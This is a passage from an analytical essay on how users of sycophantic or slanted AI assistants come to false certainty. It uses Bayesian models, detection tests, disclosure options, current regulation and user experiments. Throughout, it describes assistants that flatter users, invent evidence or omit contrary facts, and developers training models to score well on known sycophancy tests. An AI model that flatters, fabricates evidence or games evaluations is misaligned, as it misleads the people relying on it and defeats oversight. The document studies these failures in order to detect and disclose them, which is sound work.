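| Counts repeated facts as new after the facts run out | Removes fresh evidence | 40% of users become certain of the falsehood if there is one fact, 15% if there are 25 |
| Treats silence as proof | Turns missing items into false evidence | A share of decisions stays wrong indefinitely |
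| Misjudges the data behind a prediction | Distorts a correct belief about the world | Worse decisions than with no prediction |
| Treats similar assistants as independent | Overstates how much evidence is fresh | 99% confidence where 95% is justified |
| Overrates all evidence equally (80% instead of 60%) | Speeds up learning | 20% of users are temporarily 99% sure of the falsehood |
| Underrates all evidence equally (55% instead of 60%) | Slows down learning | About 115 answers to reach the truth instead of 60 |

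## Checking whether the user would notice her mistake

A mistake that reverses the drift of a user's belief does lasting harm only if she keeps making it. She might stop if she compared the answers with what she expected and found a large enough difference.

### Why Bayes' rule gives no warning

Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses in a user's model with one another, so it doesn't test whether they all fit badly. Suppose a naive user hears twenty answers in a row against the claim. Under her model, the probability of this is about 0.00004 if the claim is false and 0.00000001 if it is true. Either figure should make her question her model of the assistant, but her calculation uses only their ratio. That ratio is about 3,300 to 1, so she becomes 99.97% sure that the claim is false.

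More answers do not help the user notice her mistake. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) point out in *Which misspecifications persist?* that the standard theory therefore predicts that every misspecification will last forever. To notice her mistake, she has to compare the answers she gets with the answers her model predicts, and be willing to reject the model before she has another to replace it.

### Counting the answers

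Take a naive user who is already sure that the claim is false, although it is true, and who always says so. She expects 60% of the answers to go against the claim. After n answers, the standard error of the share she observes is √(0.24/n). If the real share differs from 60% by d, the gap reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for suspicion, when

$$n = \frac{0.96}{d^2}.$$

If the assistant invents evidence for "false" in 30% of its answers, 58% of them go against the claim. This is 2 percentage points from what her model predicts, and she would need 2,400 answers for that gap to reach two standard errors. About 75 answers were enough to make her 99% sure of the falsehood. If the assistant instead invents support for her own view half the time, 70% of the answers go against the claim, and the gap reaches two standard errors at 96 answers. With 96 answers, she has only about an even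 chance of seeing a gap of two standard errors, and she needs about 250 for a 90% chance. An assistant that always agrees with her is much easier to catch, because six unanimous answers have a probability below 5% under her model.

Some harmful assistants pass this check however long she counts. If the slant rate is exactly one third, 60% of the answers go against the true claim, as she expects. The sycophantic assistant of Batista and Griffiths also produces 60%, because it generates evidence as though her hypothesis were true. Its match with her expectation would hold for evidence of any strength and does not depend on a particular slant rate.

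The check can also signal a problem to users who are right about the claim. With the half-sycophantic assistant, a user who is sure that the claim is true gets answers supporting it 80% of the time, and after 24 answers the gap between that rate and the one she expects reaches two standard errors. She can conclude from the bad fit that she is wrong about the assistant, but not that she is wrong about the claim.

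She also has to choose what to count. Noor and Yang describe a rule, proposed by Ortoleva in 2012, under which a person follows Bayes' rule after ordinary events but reconsiders her prior after a sufficiently unlikely one. If she applied such a rule to whole sequences of answers, she would reconsider her prior constantly. Any particular sequence of 12 answers against the claim and 8 for it has a probability of about 1 in 700,000 under her model, less than the probability of 20 in a row against. Twenty in a row is suspicious because the *number* of opposing answers is far from the expected 12. The probability of exactly 12 opposing answers out of 20, in any order, is 18%.

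### Asking again from the other side

A stronger test of sycophancy is to ask the question again while stating the opposite view. Batista and Griffiths give the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?", and then whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to agree both times.

A naive user's model predicts that the assistant's answers don't depend on which view she states, so a gap that follows her stated view is evidence against the model. If she states each view in half of n questions, a gap of g between the two shares reaches about two standard errors when n = 3.84/g². The table compares this test with simple counting for a user who is sure the falsehood is true.

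| Selection rule | Answers against the true claim when she says "false" | Answers needed if she only counts | Answers needed if she states both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents evidence for "false" in 30% of answers | 58% | 2,400 | No gap to find |
| Invents evidence for "false" in a third of answers | 60% | Never enough | No gap to find |
| Invents support for her view in a third of answers | 60% | Never enough | 36 |
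| Invents support for her view in half of answers | 70% | 96 | 16 |
| Always agrees, choosing from two true items | 64% | 600 | 18 |
| Always generates evidence as if she were right | 60% | Never enough | 96 |
| Always agrees, inventing if necessary | 100% | 6 | 4 |

A single changed answer proves little. If an impartial assistant draws new evidence for each question, its two answers will both agree with what she said by chance 24% of the time. The probability of four such pairs in a row is only 0.3%.

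The test cannot detect a bias that stays the same whatever opinion she states. It can also miss sycophancy if the assistant remembers her real opinion and supports it both times, so she should run the test in a fresh session with memory switched off.

People rarely ask questions from the opposing point of view unless prompted. Batista and Griffiths review research on the *positive test strategy*, the habit of looking for cases that would occur if one's hypothesis were true. For example, people search the web for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", and they neither recognise that such queries are biased nor correct for the bias. A user who is certain of the falsehood has even less reason to argue for the truth, so she never sees the answers from which she could tell that the assistant is sycophantic.

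### What outside evidence adds

The user can detect a fixed slant by asking about a claim on another topic that she already knows to be true. Suppose she expects 60% of the answers to support the claim, but only 42% do because the assistant invents contrary evidence 30% of the time. She needs about 30 answers to notice this, instead of 2,400. This test is useful only if the assistant has the same slant on both topics.

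She can also look for honest evidence on the disputed claim itself. Among 24 honest items, about 14 will support the claim and 10 oppose it, which is two standard errors from what she expects. Adding these items to her other evidence makes almost no difference, because after 1,000 answers from the slanted assistant her log odds on the claim are about −65, and the 24 items raise them by only about 2. The items are far more useful as a check, because they suggest that the assistant and the outside source cannot both be impartial.

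She must then decide which of the two to doubt. *Learning Source Biases* (Hu, Kovach and Li, 2023) studies a person who uses familiar sources to judge the biases of unfamiliar ones. This works if she is right about the familiar sources. If she is certain of something false about them, her errors about all of them combine to distort her judgement of every new source in the same way.

For example, suppose her usual newspapers invent evidence against the claim in 30% of their reports. She is sure they are impartial, so they have convinced her that the claim is false. She then consults an honest assistant and expects 60% of its answers to go against the claim, but only 40% do. She concludes that the assistant invents evidence for the claim a third of the time, and she rejects her only honest source.

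### When a rival model can replace hers

Most people don't hold on to one model forever. Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies a person who uses one model at a time but keeps a rival in mind. After each observation she calculates the *Bayes factor*,

$$\lambda = \frac{P(\text{everything observed so far}\mid \text{rival model})}{P(\text{everything observed so far}\mid \text{current model})}.$$

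Each probability is an average over the hypotheses in that model, weighted by their prior probabilities. She switches to the rival if λ exceeds a threshold α, which is greater than 1 because people are reluctant to change their minds. Statisticians often treat a λ of 20 as strong evidence.

Ba proves that a wrong model can persist against every possible alternative, including the truth, under two conditions. The model must be able to lead the user to a stable *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which she acts on a belief that predicts exactly what she observes. She must also start with a prior probability of more than 1/α on the hypotheses that support this equilibrium.

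One of Ba's examples is an artist whose sales depend on talent, effort and demand. If he overrates his talent, he can settle at a low level of effort, like the overconfident worker described earlier. His sales there match his false beliefs exactly, so he may never reconsider them. If he underrates his talent, good sales make him think demand is high, so he works harder, and the results then make him lower his estimate of demand. He alternates between two levels of effort, and no single level of demand explains his sales at both. If he is also considering a correct model, he will eventually give up the wrong one.

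In the running example, a slant rate of exactly one third satisfies Ba's first condition, because a user who is sure of the falsehood hears the 60% she expects. The second also holds, because she gave the falsehood a prior probability of 50% and a threshold of 20 requires only 5%. By Ville's inequality, the chance that she ever switches to a given rival is at most 1/(20 × 0.5), or 10%.

At any other slant rate, the user will eventually switch to a rival account that fits better, however reluctant she is, but this may take a very long time. At a slant rate of 30%, the log of the Bayes factor in favour of the correct account grows by about 0.0008 per answer, so the Bayes factor takes about 3,600 answers on average to pass the threshold of 20. If she is already sure of the falsehood, she reaches the threshold after about 140 further answers from a half-sycophantic assistant, or six from one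 that always agrees with her.

A better-fitting model can still leave her with the wrong conclusion. As noted earlier, assuming that the claim is false and that there is a 3.3% slant towards "true" explains the 58% just as well as the truth does, and requires a much smaller change to her beliefs. People seem prone to making such small changes. Fudenberg and Lanzani cite Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022), who found that people faced with evidence they can't explain make small adjustments and typically do not arrive at the correct model.

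Complicated models are at a disadvantage even when they are correct. An informed user who considers 25 equally likely selection rules, all with different predictions, gives the right one a prior probability of only 4%, below the 5% she needs. Ba shows that some rival model could then make her abandon her own. In Ba's application to biased news, a crude two-sided view of politics can displace a correct but more complex one, leaving readers permanently polarised.

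A user who doubts her model may hedge her decisions instead of switching to another model. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies a person who hedges because she fears that none of the models she considers is true. She worries less when her models explain past observations well. A user who hears 58% where she expects 60% would therefore become less worried, even though she is wrong about the claim. One who hears 70% might start to hedge, for instance by asking a doctor before she cancels a vaccination.

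### Whether better models spread

Even if few users test their own models, a better model might spread because the people who adopt it make better decisions. Fudenberg and Lanzani study this process in a population where each generation learns from the previous one's actions and results, and models that lead to higher payoffs become more common. They ask what happens when a small group adopts a broader model than everyone else.

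If the broader model explains the existing data no better, behaviour stays the same, so every self-confirming equilibrium survives. If it explains the data better, its success depends on how the group acts on it. Suppose the old action is the only best one under every hypothesis that best fits the data. The old behaviour then survives small additions to the model, and it also survives when the group drops a whole assumption if the new explanation leads the group to a worse action.

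Suppose the claim is that a treatment works, and users of the slanted assistant refuse the treatment because they believe the claim is false. A few stop assuming that the assistant is impartial. If they attribute the 58% to a true claim and a 30% slant, they accept the treatment and do better than the others, and their model of the assistant spreads. If they attribute it to a false claim and a 3.3% slant, they keep refusing the treatment. Their model of the assistant is more accurate than before, but it brings them no benefit that others could notice.

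A group with a new model can also help others by generating new data. A half-sycophantic assistant opposes the true claim in 70% of its answers to people who say "false" and in 20% of its answers to people who say "true". When users pool their conversations, even naive readers will drift towards the truth if more than 40% of the questions come from people who said "true", so a handful of doubters in a large forum would not be enough. Fudenberg and Lanzani reach a related conclusion in models of correlation neglect, where a closed group of similar people is more likely to keep its misconceptions because its members do much the same thing and so learn little from one another.

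### Warning signs that seem irrelevant

All these checks require the user to keep the right records. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, assume that people neglect information that seems irrelevant under their mistaken theory. They are replying to a common criticism of models of false belief, that people should realise their error when they see things they thought were unlikely. In their framework, an error can persist if the data a person considers relevant look plausible to her, even if the data she ignores would prove her wrong.

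A naive user's belief depends only on the lead of one side over the other, so she has no reason to remember the total number of answers. But a lead of 20 could come from 20 unanimous answers, which ought to alarm her, or from 60 answers against the claim and 40 for it, which is what she expects. If she remembers only the lead, she can't tell these cases apart, and she may not notice even when an assistant always agrees with her.

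She has even less reason to remember what she said before each answer, since she assumes it didn't affect the answer. She may state both views many times before becoming certain, and so receive all the evidence she needs for the opposite-view test, without ever comparing the answers.

Some tasks would make her notice her mistake by accident. For instance, if she had to list the studies on each side for a report, she would see that she had none for one side.

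### Explanations that fit too well

A user who does look for a better explanation can be misled by one designed to fit the facts she has. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), cited by Ba, study how someone can persuade others by offering a new interpretation of facts they already have. In their theory, a listener accepts an interpretation if, given her prior beliefs, it makes those facts more probable than her own interpretation does.

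This condition is easy to meet after the fact. Suppose a claim is false and an impartial assistant has given the user 12 answers against it and 8 for it, which is an ordinary result. Her correct model gives that exact sequence a probability of about 1 in 700,000. If someone then tells her that a hidden pattern made the sequence inevitable, that explanation gives it a probability of 1, so it appears to fit about 700,000 times better than her correct model.

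The comparison is unfair because the storyteller could have made up a similar story for any sequence. There are 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, possible sequences of twenty answers. If she treats all those stories as one model and spreads her belief evenly over them, the model gives the observed sequence a probability of 1 in 1.05 million. The observed sequence is then about 1.5 times as likely under the correct model.

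Ba's Bayes factor includes this correction because it averages over all the hypotheses in a model. The *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (2025) considers people who compare only the best-fitting hypothesis from each model. If a rival model may contain any number of hypotheses, then no model, not even a correct one, can withstand every rival, however reluctant people are to switch. A user should therefore be wary of an explanation she heard only after the events it explains, especially from a chatbot that can fit a new explanation to everything she has told it.

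### Whether people notice

Two 2025 studies of real users, both described by Batista and Griffiths, suggest that agreement often makes people less suspicious. Rathje and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic responses higher in quality and were more willing to use the assistant again. Cheng and colleagues, who studied conflicts between people, found that participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

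A user who applied the counting check would do the opposite and doubt the impartiality of an assistant that agreed with her too much. The ratings make more sense if people judge a source by how well it matches their own views, as in the model of Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang. Participants may still have noticed the agreement, because a person can recognise flattery and think it deserved.

Chandra and colleagues cite four studies in which some people detected a chatbot's sycophancy. Some of them became more sceptical, and one compared the chatbot to a yes-man whom nobody takes seriously. Others thought its behaviour was valid or even desirable, and one said it was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

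In two of the best-known cases of delusional spiraling, Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues note that, according to the men's chat transcripts, both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

The running example suggests one reason suspicion may come too late. A naive user who has heard 30 unanimous answers against a claim has odds of about 190,000 to 1 that it is false. If she then realises that the assistant flatters her, and she ignores its later answers, her odds stay the same. To correct them, she would have to reinterpret the 30 answers she has already counted.

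## Choosing what the assistant should disclose

A user who finds out about a bias after thirty answers has to reinterpret all thirty. It is better to tell her beforehand how the assistant selects its answers, or to attach enough information to each answer that she doesn't need to know how it was selected. Whether a disclosure works depends on what she could still believe after accepting it.

### The condition for success

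Suppose a disclosure gives the complete selection rule r, and the user accepts it. She will learn the truth if the answers have different distributions under the true and the false hypothesis. If the claim is true, her log odds then rise on average by

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(a\mid H{=}1,r)\,\|\,P(a\mid H{=}0,r)\big)$$

nats per answer. If the two distributions are the same, this is zero, and nothing she learns about the rule can help her, because the answers contain no information about the claim.

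Most disclosures only shorten the list of rules the assistant might be following. The user can then be sure of learning the truth only if no remaining rule would produce the same answers she sees if the false hypothesis were true. This is the identification condition applied to the shorter list.

A long disclosure can fail this test if it leaves out the fact that matters. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a clinician who knew from the documentation what kind of model the software used, which patient characteristics it considered and how many patients it had learned from. She could still do harm because she was wrong about the treatment those patients had received. Nyberg and colleagues note that, under recent reporting guidelines, developers should describe those treatments, which would correct her false belief directly.

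### What a user gains by knowing the rule

Suppose the assistant reports only true facts but picks one against the claim whenever it has one. If it has k facts, it reports a supporting fact only when all k support the claim, which has probability 0.6^k if the claim is true and 0.4^k if it is false. The table gives the learning rates of a user who knows this rule and the value of k.

| Facts to choose from | Supporting answers if the claim is true | Supporting answers if it is false | Nats per answer if the claim is true | Nats per answer if it is false | Nats per answer (either case) if she saw every fact |
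|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 36% | 16% | 0.118 | 0.099 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6.4% | 0.124 | 0.088 | 0.243 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 1.0% | 0.092 | 0.049 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.01% | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.811 |
| Invents every answer | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | – |

With two facts, she learns faster from this slanted assistant than from an impartial one. A supporting answer now multiplies her odds by 2.25, and an opposing answer divides them by 1.31. The supporting answer counts for more because she hears one only when the assistant has found no contrary fact. If the claim is true, she is 99% sure of it after about 43 answers on average, compared with 60 from an impartial assistant. The same answers would make a naive user 99% sure that the claim is false, also after about 43 on average.

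The advantage disappears as the number of facts grows. With ten facts, a supporting answer multiplies her odds by about 58, but she gets one only about every 165 answers and needs about 350 answers on average to reach 99% confidence. If the assistant invents every answer and she knows the rule, she stays at 50%, so she avoids false certainty but learns nothing about the claim.

The user needs to know how many facts the assistant has (k), as well as the direction of its slant. If the claim is true and the assistant has five facts, 7.8% of its answers support the claim. If the claim is false and the assistant has three facts, 6.4% do. A user who is unsure of k has to tell these two rates apart, so she learns about 60 times more slowly than a user who knows k.

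### Comparing the options

A developer can disclose something about the rule, disclose something about each answer, or change the rule.

| Option | Mistake it repairs | What it leaves | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Certainty that the assistant is impartial | The size and direction of the bias | Hardly possible, since it fits almost any assistant |
| Bias rate | Giving slanted or agreeable answers too much weight | The direction of a slant, and differences between topics | Repeat the measurement on new questions |
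| Direction of the bias | Discounting the wrong side | How much to discount | Check who pays the developer, and test claims with known answers |
| Full selection rule | Any wrong assumption about selection | Answers that carry no information | Give the assistant a known set of facts and record which it reports |
| Counts of evidence for and against | Overlooking omissions and repetition | A biased search, invented items, and items of unequal strength | Rerun the search and check a sample of the sources |
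| Answer given without sight of her view | Overlooking sycophancy and the influence of memory | A slant that is the same for everyone | Ask again in a fresh session from the opposite side |
| Change to the rule | The bias itself, even for users who read nothing | Wrong beliefs about the assistant, which then do less harm | Test the old and new versions on the same questions |

**A general warning.** Chandra and colleagues present their informed user as a model of an awareness campaign, which might include journalism, public service messages or mandatory warnings on AI products. But she knows far more than a warning could convey, including how the assistant picks a sycophantic answer and how strong each piece of evidence is. She lacks only the rate π. Someone who reads that a chatbot "may agree with you too much" knows none of this, so the simulated results are close to the best a warning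 could achieve. If that reader discounted every answer equally, her beliefs would only change more slowly. If she considered every fixed slant possible, she would end up at or near 50%, like the open-minded user described earlier.

Telling the user how often the assistant invents evidence can be useful even without telling her which side it favours. Suppose the claim is true, the assistant invents evidence for "false" in 30% of its answers, and the user knows the rate but not the direction. She expects 28%, 42%, 58% or 72% of answers to go against the claim, depending on whether it is true and which way the assistant leans. Because these four figures differ, she eventually learns both the truth and the direction. But at a rate of exactly 1/6, a true claim with a slant towards "false" and a false claim with a slant towards "true" both lead to 50% of answers going against the claim, so she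 can't tell them apart. Near that rate she learns very slowly. At 20%, also telling her the direction would make her learn about 17 times faster.

A user who knows the assistant's sycophancy rate can learn the truth without having to argue the other side. If she always says "false" to an assistant that is sycophantic 50% of the time, it answers "false" 70% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false. Because she knows the rate, she learns the truth at 0.028 nats per answer.

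Disclosing the direction of a slant but not its size can make the user certain only of conclusions that go against the slant. For example, a user might know that an assistant may favour an advertiser's product, but not to what extent. A good product would get at least 60% favourable answers. If the product is bad and the slant is below one third, it gets fewer than 60%, so the user can become certain that it is bad. She can never become certain that a product is good, because a bad product with a large enough slant would get the same share of favourable answers.

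In the running example, if the assistant tells the user how many items support the claim and how many oppose it, she doesn't need to know the selection rule, because those counts contain everything relevant to the claim. With five new items behind each answer, she learns at 0.405 nats per answer, more than four times faster than if she knew the rule but saw only the item the assistant picked. The counts must include each item only once, or repetition will mislead her again. They also depend on the search. For example, a search for a vaccine's risks will return more risks than a neutral search.

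An assistant that cannot count everything could disclose how likely it is to show each kind of item. The user could then apply the correction that Zhao describes, which weights each item by the inverse of its chance of appearing. Suppose an assistant has found 100 pieces of evidence about a claim, and shows supporting ones with probability 0.2 and opposing ones with probability 0.8. The user sees 12 supporting pieces and 32 opposing ones. Dividing by the probabilities, she estimates that the assistant found 12/0.2 = 60 supporting pieces and 32/0.8 = 40 opposing ones. So 60% of the evidence supports the claim, although only 27% of what she saw did.

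The correction still works if the assistant never shows supporting items, provided that the user knows there are 100 items in total. She estimates 40 opposing items as before and infers that the other 60 support the claim. The correction fails if the assistant never shows two kinds of items, because she can't tell how many of the remaining items are of each kind. When the user sees only totals, Zhao's argument also requires the probabilities of showing each kind to stay the same from item to item. If they vary, a large number of opposing items shown could mean that many exist or that the assistant was unusually likely to show them.

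The assistant could answer the user's question in a separate session that contains neither her opinion nor her earlier conversations. In the running example, even a naive user then learns at the impartial rate of 0.081 nats per answer, whatever π is, as long as the assistant has no other bias. The developer has to remove her opinion but keep the facts about her that the answer depends on. For a question about a drug's side effects, the session should include a patient's age and other medicines but not her suspicion that the drug is dangerous.

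Chandra and colleagues recommend dealing with sycophancy directly. If the assistant invents its supporting evidence, lowering π below the threshold of 1/6 protects a naive user from lasting false certainty but not from temporary spirals, so it makes sense to lower it further.

### When the rule changes after disclosure

An assistant's rule may change once its users know about it. A developer may retrain the assistant, or the assistant may learn subtler ways to please better-informed users from their approval. The user's correction would then be out of date.

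In the running example, a moderate change in the slant does no lasting harm. Suppose the assistant slants towards "false" by inventing evidence, and the user corrects for a published slant of 30%. She will reach the truth, whichever hypothesis is true, if the real slant is between about 13% and 42%. Above 42%, she becomes certain that a true claim is false.

Below 13%, she makes the opposite mistake. Suppose the developer removes the slant entirely without telling her. If the claim is false, 40% of answers now support it. She still expects 42% if it is true and 28% if it is false, so she becomes certain that it is true. An unannounced improvement can therefore mislead the users who believed the earlier disclosure.

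The remedy for outdated rates is to publish each rate with a date and model version, and to repeat the measurement after each update. Counts and answers that the assistant gives without seeing the user's view are more robust, because the user doesn't have to correct for anything. They can still become misleading if the developer changes how the assistant searches or counts.

Developers may also game what they disclose. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews how disclosure has worked in other markets. Sellers often choose what to reveal, bury unfavourable information or make it needlessly complex. When nutrition labels were voluntary, producers of healthier foods tended to use them and others often did not. Mandatory labels shifted demand by making the bad attributes visible. Public report cards on healthcare providers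 influenced patients' choices, but also led providers to select patients by risk, which can improve a provider's figures without improving its care. A developer judged on a known set of sycophancy questions could similarly train its assistant to do well on them, so outside testers should choose new questions each time.

### When developers do not know the rule

Nobody writes down the selection rule of a trained language model. A developer can publish what it wants the model to do, but the model may do something else. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measures this gap for the company's *Model Spec*, a public document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's researchers wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 specific points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.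 Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight the test conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise. The conversations are also simple and everyday, with no attempts to trick the model. Even a score of 100% would not reveal the selection rule, since a model could follow a general instruction to be objective and still choose two facts out of ten in many ways.

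However, users need to know only how probable each of the assistant's answers is, not why it selects them. A tester can measure those probabilities without understanding the model's inner workings. For example, the tester could give the assistant a file of ten facts, six for a claim and four against, and ask about the claim many times while varying the opinion that the user states. The tester could then see which facts the assistant leaves out, whether the omissions depend on the stated opinion, and whether the assistant invents facts that aren't in the file.

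The estimate can be rough. If the real slant is 30%, roughly 190 answers about claims known to be true would usually give an estimate within 12 percentage points, which is accurate enough for the user in the running example. The harder problem is that the slant may differ between topics. Testers can measure it directly only where the answer is known or the evidence is fixed, but users most need the figure for contested questions.

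### When disclosure backfires

Telling people about a conflict of interest can make their decisions worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins with the help of advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

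Both halves of this result appear in the running example. If disclosure makes a developer feel free to let a published slant of 30% rise above 42%, the user's correction is no longer sufficient. Her correction also fails if the slant stays at 30% but she allows for only half of it. She then expects 49% of answers to go against a true claim and 66% to go against a false one. When the claim is true, 58% of the answers she hears go against it. That fits a false claim slightly better, so she still becomes certain that the claim is false.

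In later experiments, reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), people trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow his advice, partly because refusing would imply that they thought him corrupt. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could avoid conflicts often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose them.

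These experiments involved human advisers, and a user may feel less embarrassed about distrusting a chatbot. They still favour giving her a number or a count that she can use over a bare admission of bias, and having an outside body publish it. (Whether people make good use of such information about an AI is a separate empirical question.)

### What companies and laws disclose now

As of December 2026, the main disclosure documents and laws give users parts of the selection rule at best.

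OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes the Spec as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not infer such a preference from what it thinks they want to hear. This clearly opposes sycophancy, but it is a goal, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The compliance scores above predate this version.

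The Spec also can't show a user how a particular product has been set up. She can learn from it that a company building an app on OpenAI's model may ask the model to take a perspective, but not whether the app she is using does this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that under the Spec's guidance on memory, the model should use what it knows about a user to adjust its answers, silently or naturally where possible. That makes conversation smoother, but a user who doesn't know which of her past remarks affected an answer can't correct for them. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are obvious, so they do little to clarify what the model should do in difficult cases.

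**System cards.** The Anthropic system cards discussed earlier compare a new model's sycophancy with that of its predecessors. This helps a buyer choose between versions, but a user can't work out from it how much weight to give an answer. Anthropic's study of personal guidance came closer to providing this because it gave rates by topic, but those rates did not show which facts Claude had left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test with a broken search tool among its checks for deceptive interactions with users. Such tests matter for disclosure by counts, because an assistant's report that it found no contrary studies is worthless if its search failed.

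**The EU AI Act.** The transparency obligations in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must tell users when they are interacting with an AI and label AI-generated content (Chen, 2026, *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July (John, 2026, *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August*). When Article 50 took effect, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that penalties under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems were still on hold.

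Neither the notice nor the label shows how the assistant selects its answers. The statement that the user is talking to an AI is equally true whether the assistant is impartial, sycophantic or serving an advertiser, so it gives her no reason to favour any of the three. Even a general warning about bias would be more informative.

The EU's **Digital Services Act**, which regulates online platforms, comes closest to requiring platforms to disclose a selection rule. Article 27 requires them to set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, which decide what to show each user, and any options users have for changing those parameters. Platforms must explain which criteria matter most and why. A user could therefore learn which inputs the selection rule r(a | D, u, g) depends on, such as her past behaviour, but not the probabilities. The article applies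 to services that store and publish their users' content, so it may not cover a chatbot that only answers the person using it.

**US state laws.** California's 2025 law on companion chatbots (SB 243) requires an operator to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Like Article 50, it doesn't require an explanation of how the chatbot selects its answers. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots (HB 452) addresses advertising, one cause of slanted answers. A chatbot may promote a product in conversation only if it identifies the promotion as an advertisement and discloses any business ties to the advertiser.

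An advertising label of the kind Utah requires shows the user the direction of a bias. If payment affects only the labelled passages, she can fully correct her mistake by ignoring them and treating the rest as before. If payment also affects which facts the assistant mentions elsewhere, the label may mislead her, because she will assume the unlabelled text is impartial. Someone could test for this by asking the same questions with advertising on and off and comparing the unlabelled parts of the answers.

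## Testing the predictions on people and in real conversations

The calculations so far concern users who update by a stated rule. To test whether real people's beliefs change as predicted, a researcher has to know whether the claim under discussion is true, control how the assistant selects its answers, and measure what participants assume about that selection. The conversation must also be long enough, because in the running example two supporting answers raise a naive user's confidence only from 50% to 69%.

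A chatbot with the same name can follow different selection rules depending on how and when an experimenter uses it. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, in which another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and similar behavior through the programming interface that researchers normally use as on the ordinary chat page. When they tested the same programming interface two months apart, the results reversed. An experimenter therefore has to either script the chatbot's evidence or record every answer and work out its selection rule afterwards.

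Measuring people's assumptions is difficult too. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 tasks with an AI's help. After each task they learned whether the AI had been right and stated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases their answer did not change. Their beliefs may still have changed slightly in these cases. If someone is 70% confident in an AI and gives that opinion the weight of ten observations, one success should raise her confidence to 72.7%. If she rounds to the nearest ten, she will still report 70%.

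### Guessing a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their account of sycophancy in an experiment with 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule that produced them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to think of a narrower one, such as "even numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. GPT-5.1 provided the sequences for the second and third rounds, and its instructions differed between groups of participants.

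| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's stated rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To break her stated rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| With no instructions on how to choose (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The default chatbot also left people slightly more confident than before, as did the one that deliberately confirmed their guesses. Batista and Griffiths predicted this pattern. In their more direct comparison, people who saw examples that confirmed their guesses found the rule less often than people who saw examples that contradicted them, but that difference could be due to chance.

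A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise their thinking but was given no instructions about choosing sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Each group had about 100 people, so around 12 people found the rule in this group, compared with 6 in the default group. Chance could easily produce this gap, so the experiment does not show whether praise matters in addition to the choice of examples.

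Random examples may have worked better than deliberately contrary ones because they ruled out more ideas at once. The researchers' example of a contrary sequence, 2-8-14, rules out "goes up by two" but not "evenly spaced", while a random sequence such as 14-62-8 rules out both.

Such a sequence can refute a hypothesis on its own, which no single answer can do in the running example. People rated whichever rule they favoured at the time, so the fall of 56.8 points probably happened because people had given up their first idea and did not yet trust a new one. About 70% still had not found the correct rule. The AI had chosen only two sequences by the last rating, too few to show whether these people would eventually have become certain of the truth.

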